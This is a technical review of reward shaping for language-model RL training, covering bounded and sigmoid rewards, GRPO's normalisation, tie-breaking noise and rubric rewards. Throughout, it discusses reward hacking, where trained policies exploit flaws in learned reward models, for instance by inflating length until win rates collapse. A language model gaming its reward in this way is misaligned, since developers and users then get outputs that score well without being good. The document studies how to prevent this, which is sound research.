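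Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. If 1% of a model's responses were the highest-scoring string they found, the KL divergence would be about 13 and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible, but the result suggests that the ordinary over-optimisation seen in language models has another cause. They suspect that responses with large errors also tend to be worse.

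### What a bound guarantees

A bounded reward can't have heavy tails, so it rules out this failure. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove that it also limits how far the policy can drift. The reason is simple. The best policy π must do at least as well as the starting policy, which pays no penalty, so

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL} \ge E_{\text{start}}[r], \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \text{KL} \le \frac{E_{\pi}[r] - E_{\text{start}}[r]}{\beta} \le \frac{B}{\beta}$$

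for rewards between 0 and B. With a range of 1 and β at 0.1, the KL divergence can't exceed 10. With β at 0.005, the limit is 200, which is too loose to prevent much. A bound therefore protects the policy only in combination with a reasonably strong penalty, or by changing what the policy gains from higher scores.

The bound must apply to each response's reward. If a developer squashes only the average reward, a policy with heavy-tailed rewards can still bring the squashed value close to its limit while barely diverging from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that the KL penalty then favours policies with no gain in quality.

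### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues propose two principles for transforming a learned reward. It should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), meets both with a sigmoid of the score minus a reference score:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\bigl(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\bigr)$$

The reference scores $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ are the scores of M responses that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer the new response to that reference, which gives the method its name. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt cancels the reward's arbitrary zero point, so the sigmoid levels off at a comparable point for every prompt.

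At the start of training, the policy's responses are much like the references, so the difference in score is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope is 0.25 at zero, 0.105 at a lead of 2 and 0.018 at a lead of 4. A small increase in raw score therefore adds about one-fourteenth as much reward at a lead of 4 as at the start.

Fu and colleagues give another reason to bound the reward, which applies to methods such as PPO that train a critic, the network that predicts expected reward. Very large rewards make the critic's targets vary widely, which destabilizes its predictions and leads to overly large policy updates. They prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if each step's reward is between −1 and 1. With their discount factor γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A more useful limit follows from the fact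 that PAR's reward arrives only once, at the end of the response, and is between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Only the KL penalties at each token can add to that.

### Comparing PAR with other remedies

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from a public preference dataset. The reward model predicted about 70% of held-out preferences correctly. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores and seven other remedies. Three of these change the reward model:

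- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- ODIN trains separate outputs for length and quality, and uses only the quality output.
- Reg adds a penalty on the size of the scores when training the reward model.

The other four transform its scores:

- Meanstd subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation.
- Clip limits scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean.
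- Minmax rescales scores to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest so far.
- LSC takes the logarithm of a sigmoid.

The table shows the policies after one pass through the data. The length-adjusted win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and are for two-turn conversations. DeepSeek-V3 judged both benchmarks.

| Method | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
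|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Meanstd | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clip caps the reward but fails as badly as raw scores. Its limits follow the running mean, so the cap rises with the policy's scores, which may explain the failure. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score did reduce reward hacking.

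Minmax has no S-shape but comes within four points of PAR, so most of PAR's advantage over raw scores may come from the fixed range. The shape appears to matter more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high.

Other tests support using a reference and a reward that rises quickly at first. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid of the raw score without a reference did much worse. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid centred at a lead of 3. Its slope was nearly zero at the start and 0.75 at a lead of 3, so it rewarded further gains most strongly where scores were already unreliable. The policy learned slowly and then began to exploit the reward.

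The win rates in the table exaggerate the benefit for a developer who saves the policy at intervals and keeps the best version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves on the best version obtained with raw scores. PAR helps by keeping the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping time matters less. A developer can also tell roughly when to stop without running further tests, because the reward levels off at around that time.

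### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four starting models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking in three of the four models. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with raw scores. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate also collapsed with raw scores but stayed above 60% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores caused no collapse and PAR made little difference.

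PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while with PAR it ended near 62%. With Qwen, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 84% compared with 81%. This fits the explanation that PAR works partly by stabilising the critic, although GRPO also rescales the squashed rewards within each group.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, reached about 74% for Llama, well above GRPO with PAR. The experiments cover only conversational data, so they don't show whether PAR would help with reasoning tasks.

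Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons. The PAR policy's win rates were 70.0% and 71.5% by their judgments, close to the 68.5% by GPT-5-nano's, but they agreed with GPT-5-nano on individual comparisons only about 75% of the time.

### The log-sigmoid transform

The LSC method in the comparison comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start from a goal, which is to make the policy write as the starting model would if one kept only its good responses. A response counts as good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response. By Bayes' rule, the desired policy gives each response a probability proportional to

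$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)$$

With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on a reward $u$ leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{u(y)}$. The two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, which under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$u(y) = \log \sigma\bigl(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

For high scores, the log-sigmoid works much like PAR. Suppose that judges prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores, the best policy multiplies the initial ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10. With the log-sigmoid, it multiplies that ratio by 1.01. The log-sigmoid and PAR differ for responses that score below the reference, as the following table shows.

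| Lead over reference | Sigmoid | Slope | Log-sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | −2.13 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | −0.13 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | −0.02 | 0.018 |

The log-sigmoid never exceeds 0 but has no lower limit. Far below the reference it is almost a straight line, so the policy still gains reward by improving its worst responses. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so a terrible response scores hardly lower than a bad one. However, the log-sigmoid allows large negative rewards, which can destabilise a critic.

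Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal. The transform beat raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to two separate judges. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models overrated.

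Neither subtracting a reference nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own. Subtraction alone doesn't change the best policy, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than raw scores because, without a reference, its bend fell at an arbitrary score for each prompt.

LSC's poor result in Fu and colleagues' comparison doesn't necessarily contradict this. Fu and colleagues used the same weak KL penalty (0.005) for every method, whereas Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies at matching divergences.

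### Why the sum behaves like "and"

The log-sigmoid has a useful property when a response must satisfy several requirements at once. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so adding the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness gives

$$\log P(\text{helpful}) + \log P(\text{harmless}) = \log P(\text{helpful and harmless})$$

This holds if the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response.

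In an example from the paper, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties. Another has a 99% chance on one and 45% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second response's high score offsets its low one. Training with the log-sigmoid raises the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the other's by a factor of 1.8.

A sum of ordinary sigmoids gives the expected number of requirements that a response meets, so a response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 scores higher than one with 0.60 and 0.60 (1.29 against 1.20). A sum of log-sigmoids reverses the order, because it is the log of the product of the probabilities, which is 0.30 for the first response and 0.36 for the second. Each log-sigmoid term has no lower limit and can't rise above zero, so success on one property can never compensate for a disastrous failure on another.

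The independence assumption may fail when a response is ambiguous. If half the judges find it both helpful and harmless and the other half find it neither, the chance of meeting both requirements is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25.

### Keeping the order of responses

Both transforms are increasing functions, so they never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. They neither help nor harm best-of-N sampling with a single reward. The wrong answer at the 99.8th percentile would still come first. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the score of responses that look unlike the training data, which can put a correct answer ahead.

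Training a policy is different because it maximises an average, and squashing can change which policy has the higher average. The table compares a policy that always gets the same lead over the reference with one that gets either of two leads with equal probability.

| Leads over reference | Average raw score | Average sigmoid | Average log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
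| 0 or 5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Always −2 | −2.0 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| −5 or 0 | −2.5 | 0.25 | −2.85 |

The gamble between 0 and 5 has the higher raw average, but both transforms give the steady policy the higher score. They level off above the reference, so a rise from 2 to 5 adds less than a fall from 2 to 0 takes away, an effect economists call risk aversion. Below the reference, the sigmoid curves upwards, so it gives the gamble between −5 and 0 the higher score. The log-sigmoid is risk-averse everywhere, though only slightly when the leads are far below zero.

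Such gambles arise when the policy can't control the outcome, as when an agent acts in an unpredictable environment. They also arise when the policy applies one habit to many prompts. Opening with a joke, for example, might earn a lead of 5 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. If the policy could distinguish the prompts that suit a joke, it would joke only on those and avoid the gamble.

### When the caution is wanted

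This change suits a developer who wants the policy to win as many comparisons as possible, because the average sigmoid is the predicted win rate against the reference. The steady policy is predicted to win 88% of the time and the gamble 75%. The average of raw Bradley-Terry scores does not correspond to a win rate. Raising a score from 2 to 5 increases the predicted win rate only from 88% to 99%, while the smaller rise from 0 to 2 increases it from 50% to 88%.

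Caution is also sensible when the highest scores are often wrong. Suppose a lead of 5 is genuine with probability p, and otherwise the response is no better than the reference. The gamble's true average is then 2.5p, which exceeds 2 only if p is above 0.8.

The caution does harm when rare, extreme outcomes are important. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Suppose it gains 1 on 99 days and loses 200 on the hundredth, for an average loss of 1.01 a day. If a developer clips its rewards to between −1 and 1, the average becomes a gain of 0.98, so a losing strategy scores close to the maximum. The log-sigmoid would preserve the loss almost in full, but it would also lead the agent to reject the profitable reverse strategy of losing 1 on 99 days and gaining 200 on the hundredth.

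Kwa and colleagues note that clipping can be safe when the original reward is not the true goal. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

### What flattening the top gives up

Even if a bound is useful, it doesn't determine how the reward should vary within it. Wang, Lin and colleagues ask which reward between 0 and B leads to the policy with the highest true utility $u$ under a KL penalty. Raising the reward of response y changes the policy's average utility at the rate

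$$\frac{\partial E_{\pi}[u]}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{\pi(y)}{\beta}\,\bigl(u(y) - E_{\pi}[u]\bigr)$$

This is positive when the response is better than the policy's average, so the best reward is B for every response above that average and 0 for every response below it. This reward is a step function much like the one in Rayo and Becker's theory of happiness.

In their example, the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, while the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With these values as rewards and β at 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%. In their experiments, shaped rewards won or tied at least 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge.

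The step is optimal only if the developer knows the user's true utility. Wang, Lin and colleagues substitute the learned reward and rely on the bound B to limit the damage from its errors. They found the exact step too restrictive in practice, so they used a relaxed version.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue for preserving distinctions at the top and making them more accurate. They agree that errors there cause most over-optimisation, but conclude that a reward model needs to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. Their theorem assumes that the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learned reward has the same distribution but may put responses in the wrong order. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the policy's average quality is

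$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of a response with score $s$. The exponential gives high scores much more weight than low ones. With β at 0.1, a perfect reward leads to an average quality of 0.900. Reversing the order of the worse half of responses lowers this only to 0.898, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.595.

In the same model, capping the reward at 0.5 would give the better half of responses all the same reward, removing any difference in reward between good responses and the best ones.

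| Order of scores in the better half | No cap | Cap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.693 |
| Random | 0.748 | 0.693 |
| Reversed | 0.595 | 0.693 |

The cap helps if high scores are misleading, as they are when the policy exploits a flaw in the learned reward. If high scores are random, the cap doesn't raise quality, although it reduces drift from the starting model. A weaker KL penalty would bring the capped policy up to 0.75 at most. A cap therefore protects against misleading high scores but gives up the improvement that accurate ones would have brought.

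Zhang and colleagues use rubrics to make high scores more accurate. A language model compares two strong responses and adds what distinguishes them to the grading criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and measured its win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
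| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses. This was deliberate, to remove differences in taste, but it could inflate the gains. The health policies' scores on HealthBench, which uses experts' criteria, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the best one.

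Each of these rubric rewards is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so it lies between 0 and 1. Adding criteria that only excellent responses meet creates more levels near the top without extending the range. A developer can therefore limit the reward and still distinguish the best responses, if the extra levels reflect real differences in quality.

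## Ties and coarse scores in policy training

The training algorithm turns a capped or rounded reward into an advantage before the policy learns from it, which can undo the developer's changes. With GRPO, a group of equal rewards gives the policy nothing to learn from. If the rewards differ, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which brings the differences to a standard size, however small they were.

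### Groups without a signal

Suppose a policy passes a pass/fail test with probability $p$, and the developer samples $G$ responses to the prompt. All of them get the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 90% or 10% | 66% | 43% | 3% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 92% | 72% |

The loss matters more at a pass rate of 1% than at 99%, because the policy still has almost everything to learn about a prompt it rarely solves.

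DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. *What Broke & Why* recommends this "dynamic sampling" when the share of tied groups rises on a task that the developer can't make easier. With groups of eight, DAPO must draw about 1.8 groups on average to get one untied group at a pass rate of 90%, and about 13 at 99%.

A finer scale prevents ties only if the rater uses the additional scores. If a judge gives 90% of responses a 10 and the rest a 9, all eight responses in a group get the same score 43% of the time, as often as with a pass/fail test that has a 90% pass rate.

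### Small differences at full size

Squashing is meant to leave a policy little to gain once its scores are high, but under GRPO it mostly fails. For example, four responses might have scores that exceed a reference score by 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Lead over the reference | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after the sigmoid | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |
| Advantage from the raw scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
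| Advantage from the squashed rewards | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| The same without the division | −0.0015 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |

The squashed rewards differ by less than 0.003, yet their advantages are about as large as those from the raw scores. Squashing changes the spacing of the advantages, narrowing the gap between the top two responses from 0.89 to 0.23, but it doesn't make the update smaller. This may be one reason why PAR, the sigmoid method of Fu and colleagues, helped less with GRPO than with PPO.

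Without the division, squashing works as intended. In a group with leads of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the top response would get an advantage of 0.29, about 340 times that of the top response in the table.

A hard cap behaves differently because it creates exact ties. A cap at 5 would give all four responses the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. But if one response scored 4.9 and the other three were above the cap, the advantages would be −1.73 for the first and 0.58 for the rest. The capped rewards would differ by only 0.1, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means that judges would prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time.

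A developer who wants a cap or a sigmoid to weaken updates at high scores therefore has to drop the division, or divide by a spread measured over the whole batch of prompts. Implementations also usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would shrink the squashed advantages in the table by 10%, but would shrink those for leads of 12 to 15 by 98%. The constant thus determines how high scores must be before squashing has much effect.

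### Overconfidence on random outcomes

Discarding the size of a difference is especially harmful when outcomes are partly random. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 and a policy states either 0.8 or 0.9. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer.

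| Answer | Chance | Reward for stating 0.8 | Reward for stating 0.9 | Gain from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| No | 20% | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.69 |

Stating 0.9 instead of the true probability, 0.8, earns 0.04 less on average. However, in a group with one response of each kind, GRPO gives the 0.9 response an advantage of 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards 0.9. By the same reasoning, training then pushes it from 0.9 towards 0.99.

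This is the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found in their toy model. For larger groups, they derive the approximate expected advantage of stating $\hat{p}$ when the true probability is $p$:

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(r(\hat{p},1)-\mu_1\bigr) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(r(\hat{p},0)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

Here $r(\hat{p},1)$ is the reward if the answer is "yes", and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and typical standard deviation of the policy's rewards in that case. The terms with 0 are defined the same way for "no". Without the two standard deviations, the formula would give the true advantage. Once the policy leans towards "yes", $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, so the formula gives less weight to the penalty for a confident mistake.

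They found the same problem in a real task, training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, using results from laboratory experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.036 with GRPO without the division, 0.038 with PPO, and 0.040 with RLOO, a method that compares each response with the mean of the others in its group. Accuracy was 67% or 68% with every method, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

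RLOO avoids the bias because it doesn't divide by the spread. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, shows that RLOO's advantages equal GRPO's without the division, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$.

Ratings from users who disagree could cause similar trouble. If one randomly chosen user rates each group, GRPO may favour a response that 80% of users slightly prefer, even if it gives the other 20% a very bad experience.

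### When the division helps

The argument for keeping the division is that it speeds up training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply the training objective curves there, so dividing by the standard deviation produces larger steps where the objective is smooth and smaller ones where it curves sharply. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training converges faster with the division than without it.

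Larger steps are useful only if the differences they magnify are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it accounts for 1% of the reward variance in a group where quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 80% where quality has a standard deviation of 0.05. The division still gives both groups updates of the same size. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove that the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

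The 2025 paper also tested dropping the division on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With continuous scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. With right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, it made little difference.

Dropping the division can also make training worse. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies training on the sum of several rewards. With two pass/fail tests and groups of two, the division gives total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both tests. Without it, the second pair's advantages would be twice as large. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the division to call software tools failed to learn the required format, although it did well on correctness.

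Their own method normalises each reward separately and then adds the advantages, which also gives the second pair twice the weight. In the software-tool task, it scored higher than standard GRPO on both correctness and format. The version without the division matched their method on correctness but not on format. They claim that their method also gets a training signal from some groups in which the total rewards tie, such as three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. In that example, however, the advantages cancel exactly if the tests have equal weight.

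### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for training if it gives the responses the policy writes rewards that are too similar. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards over a policy's own responses to a prompt. They first put all reward models on a common scale, since multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.

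They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the learned reward. It assumes very small training steps and an exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

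Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and gives high scores only to responses that the policy almost never writes. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which puts B and C in the wrong order. If advantages are not divided by the spread of the rewards, the advantage of A is 0.01 under the accurate model and 0.63 under the inaccurate one, so the policy moves towards A much faster with the inaccurate model. Razin and colleagues prove that this difference in speed can be arbitrarily large for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every response. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the policy, because the responses a reward model separates well may be ones that another policy rarely writes.

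In the main experiment, ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as the true measure of quality. Five reward models were trained on its preferences, each with a different number of training pairs from the policy itself. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between its scores.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
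|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A policy based on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with the less accurate ones. For the first two passes through the data, some learned rewards raised true quality faster than the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner, and true quality could then fall because of reward hacking.

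After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. High variance also isn't enough by itself. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

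The main experiments used RLOO, which preserves the size of reward differences. Razin and colleagues think the argument extends to GRPO, and *MMR1* (2025) derives that, under both kinds of method, prompts with higher reward variance have a larger guaranteed improvement per update. But GRPO removes part of the problem. In the example, it would give A an advantage of 1.22 under the accurate model and 1.41 under the inaccurate one. With GRPO, low variance is a problem mainly when rewards tie exactly or noise exceeds the real differences.

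### Breaking ties with noise

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds zero-mean random noise, either uniform or normally distributed, to each discrete reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. In the main experiments, the uniform noise is at most 5% of a reward's maximum value in either direction, so a correct answer worth 2 points gets between 1.9 and 2.1.

Adding a little random noise to the rewards hardly changes the advantages in a group with both passes and failures. In a tied group, the noise is the only difference between the responses, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales it up to full size. Eight equally correct answers then get random advantages as large as those in a group with four passes and four failures. Unlike stochastic rounding, this noise carries no information about which answer is better.

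The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K and MATH, and a version that accepts images, trained on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Each group had only four responses. The table shows accuracy, using the better of the two kinds of noise in each case.

| Method and training steps | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.9% | 39.0% | 40.4% |
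| GRPO, 1,000 | 85.7% | 47.9% | 40.6% |
| ReDit, 1,000 | 89.2% | 50.0% | 43.7% |
| GRPO, 9,000 | 89.1% | 48.0% | 43.1% |
| ReDit, 9,000 | 90.8% | 52.6% | 44.7% |

Training for 1,000 steps with ReDit worked at least as well as training for 9,000 steps without it. Because earlier research had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, Wei and colleagues also tested four models from the Llama and Mistral families. ReDit improved the final accuracy of all four by 2.2 to 3.5 points. For Mistral 7B, however, accuracy was slightly lower after 1,000 steps with ReDit (58.6%) than after 9,000 steps without it (59.1%).

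The amount of noise mattered. On GSM8K, uniform noise of 1% gave a final accuracy of 89.1%, no better than plain GRPO, while 5% gave 90.8% and 50% gave 87.9%. When Wei and colleagues replaced the discrete rewards with continuous scores from a reward model, noise had almost no effect. Accuracy was 88.2% without noise and 88.1% or 88.6% with it.

These results include no measure of variation between training runs. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the 1.7-point gain there could be sampling error. The 4.5-point gain on MATH, which has about 5,000 test questions, is too large to be sampling error, but it could still depend on the particular training runs.

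The comparison with dynamic sampling is less convincing. Wei and colleagues report 88.0% for dynamic sampling and 88.2% for GRPO, but plain GRPO reached 89.1% in the main experiment. The GRPO figures in this comparison also match, at every step, those reported elsewhere for training on the reward model, so they may come from the wrong run.

It also isn't clear why ReDit works. Wei and colleagues appeal to Razin and colleagues' theorem, arguing that noise increases the reward variance. But the theorem assumes exact gradients, in which independent zero-mean noise cancels out. The noise doesn't change a response's average reward, so a flat objective stays flat on average. Wei and colleagues' own proof that the noise doesn't bias the gradient implies the same, though it leaves out GRPO's division.

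Breaking ties can't explain the effect of the noise level either, because GRPO rescales noise of 1% and noise of 5% to the same size in a tied group. The random updates may help the policy explore by moving it away from behaviours that no longer produce any signal. Or the noise may hide meaningless differences between answers. In the code for GSM8K, one of the format rewards falls by 0.001 for each stray character after the answer. If four correct answers differ only in this way, GRPO turns these differences into full-sized advantages, and noise of 5% would largely mask them.

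### Splitting a score into yes/no questions

Automatic raters that score responses from 1 to 10 produce fewer exact ties than a pass/fail test, but their scores can change from one call to the next. To measure this, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response. They compared the 16 rankings for each prompt using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and near 0 if they are unrelated. The median W across prompts was 0.614, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.59 between two rankings. They suggest that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

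For some responses, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5, the largest possible on this scale, which occurs only when half the scores are 1 and half are 10. The rater's instructions may have contributed, because they required the lowest score for any violation of a basic requirement, such as a factual error. Even a careful rater could produce a low W, because all eight responses came from the same model, and if several were equally good, no ranking of them would be correct.

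One wild score can distort a whole group under GRPO, because it changes both the mean and the standard deviation. ODRPO limits the damage by replacing the score with a series of yes/no questions, asking whether it is at least 2, at least 3 and so on up to 10. It calculates a separate advantage for each question and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

where $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if response $i$ scored at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that question. Questions on which the whole group agrees contribute nothing. The table shows the effect when the rater gives the weakest of four responses a 1 instead of a 6.

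| Scores | GRPO advantages | ODRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −3.31, −1.00, 1.00, 3.31 |
| 1, 7, 8, 9 | −1.69, 0.24, 0.56, 0.88 | −11.97, 1.89, 3.89, 6.20 |

Under GRPO, the error shrinks the gap between the responses that scored 7 and 9 from 1.79 to 0.64. Under ODRPO, this gap stays at 4.31, but the misrated response gets a much larger penalty because it now fails five more questions.

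Patel and colleagues reduce this penalty by weighting the questions. Their "Gini" weights are

$$w^{(k)} = \sqrt{k}\,\bigl(0.1 + 4\mu^{(k)}(1-\mu^{(k)})\bigr)$$

which favour questions that divide the group evenly, with a preference for higher scores. A second version, "Gini-Med", also gives less weight to questions far below the group's median score. In the example, this leaves the question "at least 2" with about a fifth of the weight of "at least 7", even before the factor $\sqrt{k}$.

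ODRPO does little about near-ties. If seven responses score 8 and one scores 9 by mistake, only one question divides the group. Without weights, the advantages are the same as GRPO's, 2.65 for the response that scored 9 and −0.38 for the others. Gini weights give such a question about half the weight of one that splits the group evenly. If all eight responses score the same, every question has the same answer for all of them, so the policy still learns nothing. The method also doesn't estimate how often the rater errs, whereas corrections for flipped labels do.

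There is also a theoretical argument for the split. With more than two reward levels, GRPO's average update isn't the gradient of any single objective, so the policy isn't climbing towards a well-defined maximum. With ODRPO's unweighted questions and large groups, it is the gradient of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_k \arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$$

averaged over the prompts, where $P_k$ is the probability of scoring at least $k$. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gini-Med weights and normalisation across a batch both break this guarantee. Their experiments used batch normalisation, so the theorem doesn't cover the versions they tested.

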